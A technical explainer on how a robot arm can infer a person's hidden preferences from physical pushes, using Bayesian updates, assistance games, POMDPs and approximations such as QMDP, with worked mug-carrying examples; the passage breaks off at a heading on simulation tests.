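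In the population where half of users want the mug low, suppose each user wants the same as yesterday with probability s. If the robot knows that a user wanted the mug low yesterday, lowering it today earns 6s − 3.5 on average, which is 1.9 when s = 0.9. For users who wanted it high, the robot keeps it high and earns 0. The average over both groups is then 0.95, compared with 0 for the best factory setting and 1.25 for knowing today's θ. At s = 0.5, yesterday's preference doesn't help predict today's, so the robot's best choice before the first push is to keep the mug high.

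### Interpreting a push that contradicts the stored preference

Suppose the robot has stored that the owner wants the mug low, and one morning somebody pushes it up. The push may have been a slip, the owner may have changed their mind, or a different person may be pushing. Say the prior probabilities are 85% for the same owner with the same preference, 5% for the owner now wanting it high, and 10% for another person, who is equally likely to want it high or low. People push in the direction they want nine times in ten. Bayes' rule then gives:

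| Upward pushes in a row | Same preference | Changed preference | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 1% | 49% | 49% |

Three pushes practically rule out slips if the errors are independent. But more pushes won't show whether the owner's preference has changed or a different person wants the mug high, because both lead to the same pushes. The simplest way for the robot to find out is to ask who is there. It could also look at other features, because a different person is likely to differ in several weights at once, such as the weight on the arm's distance from their body, while the owner may have changed their mind only about height.

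The robot can follow the push on this trip in any case, since somebody there wants the mug higher. But a sensible rule is to overwrite the stored preference only when the robot knows who is pushing and the change has lasted several days. Otherwise a weekend guest could undo months of corrections.

A lasting change in someone's pushes can also come from improved skill. Moorman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people got better at guiding a robot by hand over several sessions. Someone who used to tilt the cup accidentally while pushing it down may stop doing so, but the robot shouldn't infer from this that they now care more about tilt.

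The robot can even cause the change. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a robot which adapts to a person's preferences alters their behaviour, which in turn alters their preferences. After a month of low trips, the mug's owner may prefer them partly out of familiarity. The additive model has no term for this, because it treats the user's preference as independent of the robot's past actions.

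### A preference that can differ in every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a robot can still learn when the person's preference θ may change in every round of an assistance game repeated over T rounds. In each round, the person acts on their current θ, and the robot sees the action and responds. The shared reward lies between 0 and 1. The preferences can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on what happens during play.

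Under these conditions, the robot can't rely on yesterday's preference, but it can learn how to respond to each of the person's actions. Performance is compared with that of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight, one that assigns an action to each θ and one that assigns a response to each action. Even a small problem with ten preferences, five possible pushes and five responses has 5¹⁵ such pairs, or about 30 billion.

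Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can use efficient learning algorithms that together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the robot agree beforehand on a code in which strings of the person's actions stand for robot policies, the total shortfall grows only as about √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds.

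The 63% comes from diminishing returns. A robot policy is a list of actions and responses, and in each round the person picks the entry that best suits their current θ. A new entry adds less when the list already contains good ones. Because of this, known algorithms can find a list at least 63% as good as the best one without searching every possible list. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems widely believed to differ, are the same.

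The person's learning algorithm changes its strategy only rarely, which gives the robot time to learn what each action means, and the robot's algorithm adapts quickly when the strategy does change. For the mug, this suggests that it matters more that a downward push keeps the same meaning than that the owner wants the same height every day.

A guarantee of 63% can be weak in practice. In the mug example with half of users on each side, rescale the rewards so that −3.5 becomes 0 and 2.5 becomes 1. Knowing θ then earns 0.79 on average, and 63% of that is 0.50, but simply keeping the mug high earns 0.58. The guarantee alone thus doesn't ensure that a robot does better than a factory setting. (A problem this small is easy to solve exactly, so nobody would need to settle for 63%.)

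The theorems also assume that the robot observes the reward after every round, though not θ, whereas a real arm has no sensor for its user's satisfaction. The person must also follow a particular learning algorithm. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits on what any algorithm can learn if preferences can react to earlier play, as they would if the robot's habits shaped them. Finally, each round consists of one action by the person and one response by the robot, while a mug trip involves many pushes and torques under a single θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list such long interactions as a direction for future work.

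## Restating the problem with the objective hidden

The mug's owner may push the arm several times on a single trip, and the simplest assumption is that one fixed θ underlies all of those pushes. The arm can sense the pushes but not θ. Losey and colleagues therefore treat θ as part of the state, which the robot has to infer, instead of as a constant that a designer sets in the reward formula.

### What the robot can and can't see

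The state is now the pair (x, θ). The robot measures x, so its belief only has to cover θ. Most of the problem stays as it was:

| Part of the model | θ known | θ hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State | x | (x, θ), with only x visible |
| Robot's action | u_r | u_r |
| Observation | x | x and the push u_h |
| Transition | f moves the arm | f moves the arm, and θ stays constant |
| Reward | θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖² | The same, but the robot can't see how much it earns |
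| Policy | An action for every x | An action for every combination of x and belief b(θ) |

The robot must not see its reward because it could infer θ from the reward. If a low step earned +1, the robot would know at once that the person wanted the mug low.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes this kind of problem as a collection of MDPs that share the same states. The three-step mug task has two MDPs, one with θ = +1 and one with θ = −1. They have the same heights and mechanics and differ only in their rewards. The robot spends the whole trip in one of them without knowing which.

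In a typical POMDP, an observation tells the robot something and does nothing else. When the office robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' example sees the goal, seeing it doesn't move the robot or cost anything. A push does both. Losey and colleagues call their POMDP atypical for this reason, and the Bellman equation shows what it involves:

V(x, b) = max over u_r of Σ b(θ) P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) [ r(x, u_r, u_h; θ) + γ V(x′, b′) ]

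The sum runs over every θ and every push u_h. Everything inside the sum except the current belief depends on the push. The push has a probability that depends on θ, enters the reward through the person's effort, helps move the arm to x′, and changes the belief to b′.

A robot that solved this equation would account for the pushes it expects when planning. It might leave some of the work to the person if λ were small. It might also choose a motion partly to learn more about θ, since users with different objectives would react differently.

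### How likely each push is

The equation needs the observation model P(u_h | x, u_r; θ). If every push is equally likely whatever θ is, the probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule and the belief never changes. This is the model behind a controller that treats pushes as random disturbances. Losey and colleagues instead assume that people tend to choose pushes that lead to good results by their own standard:

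P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ) / ∫ exp Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ) dũ

The numerator is e raised to the Q-value of the combined torque. The denominator adds up the same quantity over every push ũ the person could have made, so the probabilities sum to one. The best push is the most likely, but slightly worse ones are nearly as likely, so the model allows for clumsiness.

Before this form was applied to pushes, Ramachandran and Amir used it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) to infer an expert's reward from the expert's actions. They multiplied the Q-value by α, which expresses confidence in the expert. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and at very large α the expert almost always picks the best one. Losey and colleagues' formula has no α, so the scale of the rewards has the same effect. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best motion unchanged but makes the modelled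 person more precise.

Too much confidence in the person can make the robot perform worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a similar setting in simulations where a person guided a robot around a grid and the robot then had to act alone. Regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knows θ, was lowest at an intermediate setting. The robot learns nothing if it expects random behaviour. If it expects perfection, many values of θ predict exactly the same path, so the person has no way to show it which one is right.

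Take the start of the three-step mug trip, with the arm about to carry the mug high. The person can push it down or leave it alone (ignore the effort for now). For someone with θ = +1, pushing it down leads to a total of 2.5. Leaving it alone leads to 1.5, because the model assumes that the arm will lower the mug itself one step later. The probability of a push is therefore

e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^1.5) = 0.73

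For someone with θ = −1, who wants the mug high, a downward push leads to one low step and two changes of height, for a total of −2, while leaving the mug alone leads to 0. In this model, that person pushes the mug down with probability 0.12.

### Updating the belief after a push

For simpler arithmetic, suppose that the probability of a downward push is 0.8 if θ = +1 and 0.1 if θ = −1, and that the robot starts out thinking the two values equally likely. After a downward push, Bayes' rule gives

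b′(+1) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89

If the robot had started with a probability of only 0.1 that the person wants the mug low, the same push would give

b′(+1) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47

The effect of a push is easier to see in odds. A push is eight times as likely under θ = +1, so it multiplies the odds by 8, from 1:1 to 8:1 in the first case and from 1:9 to 8:9 in the second. The absence of a push is also evidence. It has probability 0.2 under θ = +1 and 0.9 otherwise, so it multiplies the odds by 2/9. If the robot started with a probability of 0.5 for θ = +1 and felt no push, that probability would drop to 0.18.

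The robot's next move may not show how much it has learned. Suppose the push was too light to shift the mug, and two steps remain. If p is the probability that θ = +1, the average θ is 2p − 1, and lowering the mug for the two steps is worth 2(2p − 1) − 0.5, which is positive only if p is above 0.625. The robot that started at 0.5 lowers the mug. The one that started at 0.1 keeps it high, although its belief moved almost as far, from 0.1 to 0.47. A second push raises that belief to 0.88, and with one step left the threshold is 0.75, so the robot lowers the mug. The owner probably thinks it ignored the first push and obeyed the second.

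Multiplying the odds by 8 twice assumes that the two pushes are independent given θ. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the expert follows a fixed policy that doesn't depend on earlier events. A person who pushes harder because the first push had no effect violates that assumption.

### Pushes meant to teach

The value of 1.5 for leaving the mug alone assumes, as the Q-value in Losey and colleagues' observation model does, that the robot will behave optimally after the present step. This means the robot will know θ by then whether or not anyone pushes. A person who believed this would have no reason to teach the robot and would push only to get the mug to a better place one step sooner.

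The light push in the last example doesn't fit this account. It left the mug where it was, so it has the same Q-value as not pushing, and under the formula the robot should treat the two the same way. Not pushing is more likely from someone who wants the mug high, so the push would make the robot less inclined to lower the mug. People do tap or nudge things to make a point, but the model doesn't account for that.

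Suppose instead that the person thinks the arm will keep the mug low for the whole trip if they push it down now and high if they don't. For θ = +1, the push is then worth 2.5 more than leaving the mug alone, rather than 1 more, and the probability of a push rises from 0.73 to 0.92. For θ = −1, a mistaken push would put the mug low for all three steps, for a total of −3.5, and the probability of a push falls from 0.12 to 0.03. The push therefore multiplies the odds that θ = +1 by about 32 instead of 6, and a robot that started at 0.1 would move to 0.78 instead of 0.41. The difference comes entirely from what the robot assumes the person was trying to do, since the push is the same in both cases.

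Assistance games, which Losey and colleagues acknowledge as the more general formulation, allow for teaching because the person knows that the robot is learning and chooses actions with that in mind. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the person's action depends only on the visible state and θ, the person is part of the environment and the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. If the person also plans for changes in the robot's belief, their behaviour depends on the robot's policy and the problem is a game.

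Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved by example that teaching can be the better policy. In their example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ = 0.49, so that the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1. The robot infers that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

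For someone who prefers staples, the pair earns 92(1 − θ) if the person makes two staples and 51 if they make one of each. Making one of each earns more when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, a person should make one of each for every θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert who is not teaching would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same thing in the grid simulations. The expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned where that place was and little else. A demonstration designed to teach also included the second-best area. Across 500 randomly chosen objectives, robots that received teaching demonstrations had significantly lower regret.

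Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot that doesn't expect teaching can be impossible to correct in time. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will place one more. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A person who isn't teaching always plays the side for the first shape and plays it half the time for the second, so seeing a block at the side only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot's prior for that shape is b, its belief becomes

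2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.1 that is 0.18, and it stays below one half for any b below 1/3. The robot then puts its own block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also finishes the wrong shape. The person cannot prevent this by being more careful, because the robot's assumption about them causes the failure.

A robot that expects the person to teach it instead concludes from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this more clearly, at no loss, by placing their block on top. The robot can therefore identify the shape from one move, whatever its prior was.

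This works because the clear signal loses no task reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own set of signalling actions, and using them loses no task reward, then one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game. Their result assumes a fully rational person in the limit, and they tested it in simulation on the block task. With an arm and a mug, signalling usually reduces the reward, since every push takes effort and may tilt the mug.

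It is less clear whether a robot should assume that its user is teaching it. Malik and colleagues simulated a person and a robot cooking together, where the robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup starts on the tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because starting on any ingredient might lead the robot to infer soup. The pair always made the right dish when the person taught in this way, but failed up to half the time when the person acted as if alone and the robot inferred the recipe from that.

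Malik and colleagues also paired robots built for the game with simulated people who didn't teach. These pairs made the right dish about 70% of the time when the person was perfectly rational and about 40% of the time when the person was error-prone. When the person taught, the pair succeeded over 90% of the time, even if the person made errors. The researchers' pilot study gave some encouraging evidence that real people do teach, but they describe it as very preliminary.

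Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer the worry about mismatches by pointing out that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is wrong. That seems right for a deliberate push. But the added responsiveness is a drawback when the push is accidental, because a robot that multiplies its odds by 32 would treat a bumped elbow as a firm instruction.

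### Turning the game back into a POMDP

Planning is normally far harder than in a POMDP when two players have different information, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. An assistance game avoids most of this difficulty because both players see the state and each other's actions, and the only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that any assistance game with |S| visible states and |Θ| possible objectives can be rewritten as a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states. The mug example has two heights, three steps and two values of θ, so its POMDP has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP yields the same total reward.

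The proof introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ, such as "push down if θ = +1, do nothing if θ = −1". The person applies the rule to their own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from the resulting action.

The number of states stays small, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A rule assigns one of the person's |A_H| actions to each of the |Θ| objectives, so the coordinator chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| combinations of a rule and a robot action, where |A_R| is the number of robot actions. With five pushes, five torques and ten possible objectives, that is 5¹⁰ × 5, or almost 49 million choices at every step.

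Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. A planner that works backwards from the end of the task has already computed how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions, so it can compute the person's best action separately for each θ and discard all the other rules. This reduces the number of choices from 49 million to five, and the policy is still optimal. The method also works for people who make errors, as long as the probability of each action depends on its Q-value.

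In a cooking task with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, then ran out of memory at four. The new method took 0.11 seconds for three recipes and 0.31 seconds for six.

The reduction finds the best pair of policies, but a designer can program only the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both is infeasible. If the mug's owner doesn't know the convention that doing nothing means "sandwich", the robot's half of the optimal pair may serve them badly. The person and the arm had the same difficulty with the box at the pillar, except that here the person and the robot have to agree on what the person's actions mean.

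### When the average objective is enough

Hidden parameters don't always call for a POMDP. A robot that can get no more evidence about θ should solve the MDP for its average θ, as the example of the 90 staples showed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived this rule by extending a theorem by Ramachandran and Amir.

The argument is short. Fix a policy π, and let Φ(π) be the total of each feature that it is expected to produce. Leaving out effort, the policy is worth θ·Φ(π) to a person with objective θ. The robot doesn't know θ, so it averages over its belief:

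E[θ·Φ(π)] = E[θ]·Φ(π)

The right-hand side is the policy's value to a person whose objective is the average. The policy that maximises one side also maximises the other. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for any reward function over a finite set of states. It holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards.

When evidence about θ can arrive, we can no longer treat Φ(π) as the same for every θ. If people push, a policy that reacts to pushes produces low trips for some users and high trips for others. Its features then depend on θ, so they can't be factored out of the average over θ.

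Averaging also requires the possible objectives to be on the same scale. For a single known user, doubling θ and λ together changed nothing. If the robot gives equal odds to θ = +1 and θ = −1, the average is 0. But rewriting the second user's objective as θ = −2 with a doubled λ makes the average −0.5, and the robot then leans towards keeping the mug high. One way to prevent this is to fix the same λ for everyone, which measures each person's preferences against their own effort but assumes that effort matters equally to all of them.

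Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, found a case in between. Suppose the robot learns nothing gradually, but at each step there is a fixed probability p that the person tells it the whole of θ. Perhaps the mug's owner is in the next room and might walk in at any moment. Until then the robot should solve an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(x) = (1 − p) · E[R_θ(x)] + p · E[V_θ(x)]

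and with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R_θ is the reward under θ, and V_θ(x) is the most that the robot could earn from state x if it knew θ. The first term is the average reward again. The second favours states from which the robot could still do well under many different objectives. A robot that doesn't know whether the owner takes milk should therefore hold off pouring it, even if most people do, provided it expects to find out soon.

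The problem stays an MDP because the belief can take only two values, the original belief and certainty, and the robot's actions don't affect when it changes. Pushes violate the second requirement because people push when the robot is doing something wrong, so the robot's motion affects when it learns.

### What the pushes are worth on the mug trip

The three-step mug task is small enough to solve with θ hidden. The rewards are the same as before, and θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After the first step, the person pushes if and only if the mug is at the wrong height. The push has an effort penalty of 0.25 and doesn't move the mug, so its only benefit is the information it gives the robot. It is still worthwhile, because correcting the height for the last two steps is worth 1.5 for either value of θ.

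As in the factory example with half of users on each side, a robot that knows θ averages 1.25.

If the owner cannot push, the robot plans for the average θ, which is 0, so it keeps the mug high and earns an average reward of 0. A robot that ignores pushes does the same, and it also earns 0 if the owner knows that pushing won't work and doesn't try. If the owner does push once, the average reward falls to −0.125.

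If the arm treats pushes as evidence, it should start high and wait. A user with θ = +1 then gets nothing from the first step, loses 0.25 by pushing, and gets 1.5 from the remaining two steps, for a total of 1.25. A user with θ = −1 has nothing to correct and gets 0, so the average is 0.625. If the arm instead lowers the mug at once, a user with θ = +1 gets the full 2.5. A user with θ = −1 gets −1.5 for the first step, −0.25 for the push and −0.5 for raising the mug again, for a total of −2.25. The average is then 0.125. When the arm starts high, it learns θ either way, because if the user doesn't push after the first step, it can infer that the height was right.

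At even odds, the pushes recover half of what the robot loses by not knowing θ. The remaining 0.625 is the most reward the robot should give up to learn θ before the trip instead of during it. If answering a question about the mug would bother the owner by less than that, the robot should ask.

The same calculation works for any probability p that θ = +1. Without pushes, lowering at once is worth 6p − 3.5 and staying high is worth 0. With pushes, lowering at once is worth 4.75p − 2.25 and starting high is worth 1.25p.

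| Probability that θ = +1 | Average reward, θ known | Pushes as evidence | No pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 2.025 | 1.9 |

If no push is possible, the arm should lower the mug at once only if p is above 0.583. The possibility of a push raises that threshold to 0.643, so between the two values the arm should hold back only because it might be corrected.

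Pushes change how the robot's two possible mistakes compare. Without pushes, wrongly staying high loses 2.5 and wrongly going low loses 3.5. A push cuts each loss by 1.25, to 1.25 and 2.25. Wrongly going low is then 1.8 times as bad as wrongly staying high, up from 1.4 times, because undoing it takes an extra change of height. The robot therefore needs to be surer before it goes low. If the arm had started low, the same reasoning would have made the robot slower to raise the mug.

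Pushes help most when the robot is close to undecided. They add 0.65 to the average reward at p = 0.6, compared with only 0.125 at p = 0.1 or 0.9. They would help less in every row if the person sometimes failed to push or pushed by accident, as happens with the push probabilities 0.8 and 0.1.

### How much harder the problem becomes

Backward induction on a ten-step version of the mug task with θ known needs two Q-values for each of two heights at each step, or 40 in all. With θ hidden, the robot's plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of pushes. If there is either a push or no push after each step, a ten-step plan has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points with two options at each, so there are 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, different plans. Good algorithms don't list them all, but in theory an efficient method that works for every POMDP is unlikely to exist.

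Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis classified both problems by computational difficulty in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Solving an MDP is complete for P, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The partially observed version is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. Nobody has proved that the hardest PSPACE problems need more than polynomial time, but most computer scientists expect that they do. A third version, in which the robot gets no observations, is complete for NP, which probably lies between P and PSPACE.

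They also found that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, a robot with limited time and memory during the task most likely couldn't carry out an optimal policy for every problem of this kind. The PSPACE result applies to tasks of limited length. For tasks without an end, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites a 1999 proof by Madani and others that no algorithm can always decide whether a good enough policy exists.

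In the robot arm's POMDP, only θ is hidden, and θ never changes. Fern and colleagues proved that this restriction doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Their model hides only the person's goal, and finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. The person's unpredictable choices make the problem as hard as uncertain mechanics would.

However, Fern and colleagues call the cases in their proof pathological. The person acts at random and reveals practically nothing about the goal until the task is over, when the information is useless. The owner of the mug, by contrast, reveals a lot with one push in the first second.

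Three conditions rule out the strange cases: the person is competent without help, the person accepts help whenever it is useful, and unwanted help does no harm. Under these conditions, a robot that offers the help most likely to be useful right now does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected loss is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the robot is at the start. With 16 equally likely goals, it misses at most four chances to help on average, because each wrong guess rules out at least half of the goals the robot still thought possible.

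An arm carrying a mug doesn't meet the third condition, because a wrong motion loses reward even if the person corrects it later. The problem can also be hard when tasks are short. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the 63% limit on efficient algorithms holds even though each round has only one action and one response. The robot and the person in that game have to settle on a meaning for every action at once, and the number of possible codes becomes very large. A fixed observation model like the one for pushes removes that part of the problem by setting in advance what each push means, but it is wrong about people who mean something else.

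## Approximating the hidden-objective problem on a real arm

For an arm with seven joints and three features, the state contains fourteen numbers the robot can measure and three weights it can't. The arm also has to respond while the person is still holding it. Losey and colleagues note that a solver from 2017 could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four numbers in its state. So they simplified the problem by having the robot plan as if it will learn θ after the present step, keep one estimate of θ instead of a belief, and work with whole paths instead of policies.

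### Planning as if θ is about to be revealed

The QMDP approximation, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995, assumes that the hidden part of the state will become visible after the present step. From then on the problem would be an ordinary MDP, which the robot can solve separately for each θ. The value of a torque is the average of those solutions under the current belief:

Q(x, u_r, b) = Σ b(θ) Q(x, u_r; θ)

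The robot applies the torque with the highest average, updates its belief by Bayes' rule if the person pushes, and repeats the calculation. The assumption is usually false, but the robot makes it again at every step.

In the three-step mug task described earlier, p is the probability that the person wants the mug low (θ = +1). If the arm lowers the mug at once, a user with θ = +1 gets 2.5. A user with θ = −1 gets −1.5 for the first step and −0.5 when the robot learns θ and raises the mug, for a total of −2. If the arm starts high, the total is 1.5 for θ = +1 and 0 for θ = −1. QMDP therefore compares 4.5p − 2 with 1.5p and lowers the mug at once only if p is above 0.667.

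The exact threshold was 0.643. QMDP's threshold is higher because it leaves out the 0.25 that the person loses by pushing. Wrongly starting low then looks twice as bad as wrongly starting high, when it is actually 1.8 times as bad, so a robot using QMDP is slightly too cautious about going low. This hardly matters here, since the robot loses at most 0.083 per trip.

A more serious drawback is that a QMDP robot never tries to find anything out. Suppose the owner is across the room and can't reach the arm, but can answer a question. Asking during the first step, with the mug still high, carries a penalty of 0.1 for bothering the owner. At even odds, asking is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.65. Without asking, the robot learns nothing and can do no better than 0. But QMDP values staying high without asking at 0.75, because it assumes that the robot will learn θ anyway. So the robot doesn't ask, makes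 the same mistake at the next step, and keeps the mug high for the whole trip.

Losey and colleagues see an advantage in the approximation, because the robot plans as if it will finish alone and so never relies on the person's pushes. But Bajcsy and colleagues expected that robots with more features to learn about would need to gather information actively. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) simulates an example in which a robot doesn't know whether it may carry coffee over the user's laptop. The method looks for where to put the laptop so that a correction would leave the robot least uncertain.

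### One estimate instead of a belief

A belief over several continuous weights takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of computation to plan with. Losey and colleagues replace it with θ̂, the most probable value, and the robot plans as though θ̂ were the person's true θ.

In the mug task, acting on the most probable θ loses more than QMDP does. When p is 0.51, the most probable value is +1, so the robot treats θ = +1 as certain and lowers the mug at once. That earns about 0.17 on average, while starting high and waiting for a push would earn 0.64. The task exaggerates the problem because θ has only two values, which are far apart. If the belief is a bell curve, the most probable θ is also the average θ, which is the right objective for a robot that will get no more evidence.

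A single estimate also doesn't record how sure the robot is, so it gives no guidance on how far the next push should move it. A robot that has felt fifty pushes should normally change its estimate less after another one than a robot that has felt none. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* addresses this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. In the simplest case, with one constant weight and a starting uncertainty equal to the noise in each measurement, the estimate moves halfway towards the first measurement, a third of the way towards the second and a quarter of the way towards the third. (Even a full distribution covers only objectives that the robot can represent, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out.)

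### From a push to an intended path

For planning, the robot already uses paths in place of policies. It finds the best path for θ̂ and follows it using spring-and-damper control. Learning needs a similar shortcut because the observation model in the POMDP depends on the Q-value of every push under every θ, and computing those values would mean solving the MDP again for each θ.

Losey and colleagues instead use the push to guess the whole path that the person would like the arm to take. They call it the intended trajectory, ξ_h, and compute it by bending the robot's planned path ξ_r:

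ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h is a list with one entry per timestep, containing the push at the current timestep and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given push bends the path, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over neighbouring points.

Suppose the path has five points, with the first and last fixed. The person pushes down at the middle point, hard enough to move it by 10 centimetres. If the push were not spread along the path, only that point would move, leaving a sharp notch. If A is chosen to penalise differences between the shifts of neighbouring points, the three inner points move down by 5, 10 and 5 centimetres. A push of the same strength at the second point would move them down by 7.5, 5 and 2.5 centimetres. This turns a push at one moment into a smooth path that the robot can compare with its own.

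This step also prevents the method from learning preferences about timing. The push bends the path, but doesn't show whether the person wanted the arm to arrive sooner or to slow down near the table. Both versions of the work acknowledge that learning such preferences would require another way of inferring ξ_h, or a return to policies.

### Deriving the update

The new observation model assumes that people tend to intend paths that score well under their own θ and don't stray too far from the robot's path:

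P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp[θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²]

As before, Φ is the total of each feature along a path. To get a probability, we have to divide by the same expression summed over every path the person might have intended. Losey and colleagues approximate that sum using only the region around the robot's own path, which gives

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp[θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²]

The approximation is most reasonable when θ is close to θ̂, because ξ_r is the best path for θ̂ and may be a poor one for a very different θ.

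The robot also has a prior, a bell curve with variance α around its initial estimate θ̂⁰. If the pushes are independent given θ, the most probable θ is the one that maximises

Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / (2α)

where the sum runs over all timesteps so far. The term with λ has dropped out because it doesn't contain θ. What remains favours weights under which the intended paths beat the robot's paths, but penalises moving far from the initial estimate. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

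θ = θ̂⁰ + α Σ (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Each new push adds one term to the sum, so the robot only has to add that term to its latest estimate:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

If the intended path is closer to the table than the planned one, the robot increases the weight on closeness. It then replans from start to goal with the new weights and follows the new path. It repeats this at every timestep, so the arm can change course while the person is still pushing.

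Earlier methods for learning from corrected paths used nearly the same formula to improve the robot's next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues derived theirs from the POMDP and applied it during the current attempt.

Under the approximated model, a push moves the bell curve without narrowing it, so the variance is still α after a hundred pushes. The robot would gain nothing by tracking its uncertainty unless it also used a better observation model.

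The absence of a push also no longer counts as evidence. If nobody pushes, ξ_h equals ξ_r and the estimate does not change. Under Bayes' rule, a step without a push reduced the probability that the person wanted the mug low.

A push twice as hard bends the path twice as far, so it changes the weights about twice as much. Holding the arm for longer has a similar effect, because every timestep adds another update. Two people with identical preferences can therefore teach the robot different weights if one of them is stronger.

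### Pushes that change more than the person meant

It is hard to push a seven-joint arm in a way that changes only one thing. Someone lowering a cup may also tilt it or pull it towards themselves.

Suppose the features are closeness to the table and closeness to the person, the learning rate α is 1, and the robot starts with θ̂ = (0, 0). The person wants the cup lower, but also pulls it slightly towards their body, so the feature change is (0.4, 0.1). The update gives

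θ̂ = (0, 0) + 1 × (0.4, 0.1) = (0.4, 0.1)

and the robot now has a weight of 0.1 on being near the person, which they never asked for. To get rid of it, they have to push the arm away from themselves by the same amount, preferably without disturbing the height.

Losey and colleagues tried letting each push change only one weight. The robot updates the weight of the feature that changed most, so the same push gives θ̂ = (0.4, 0). The person can still correct several features on one trip, because the robot chooses again at every timestep.

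Their original idea was to have the robot work out how the best path responds to each weight, then pick the weight whose pattern fits the push. Changing one weight usually changes several features of the best path. In the earlier example, the low path scored 0.7 more than the high one on closeness to the table but 0.4 less on directness, so someone who cares only about closeness still changes both. Computing these responses takes too long during a push, so they assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature.

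Picking the largest change doesn't help when two features change by the same amount, as when a cup stands next to a laptop and the person pulls the arm away from both. In that case, Ngui and colleagues had to move the objects to find out which one mattered. They also taught robots to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup, using one set of example motions with an open cup and another, marked as showing no preference, with a closed cup. Two of their models then had almost no error for the closed cup. The existing method they compared against had no input for whether the cup was open, so it treated both cups alike.

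### Tests in simulation

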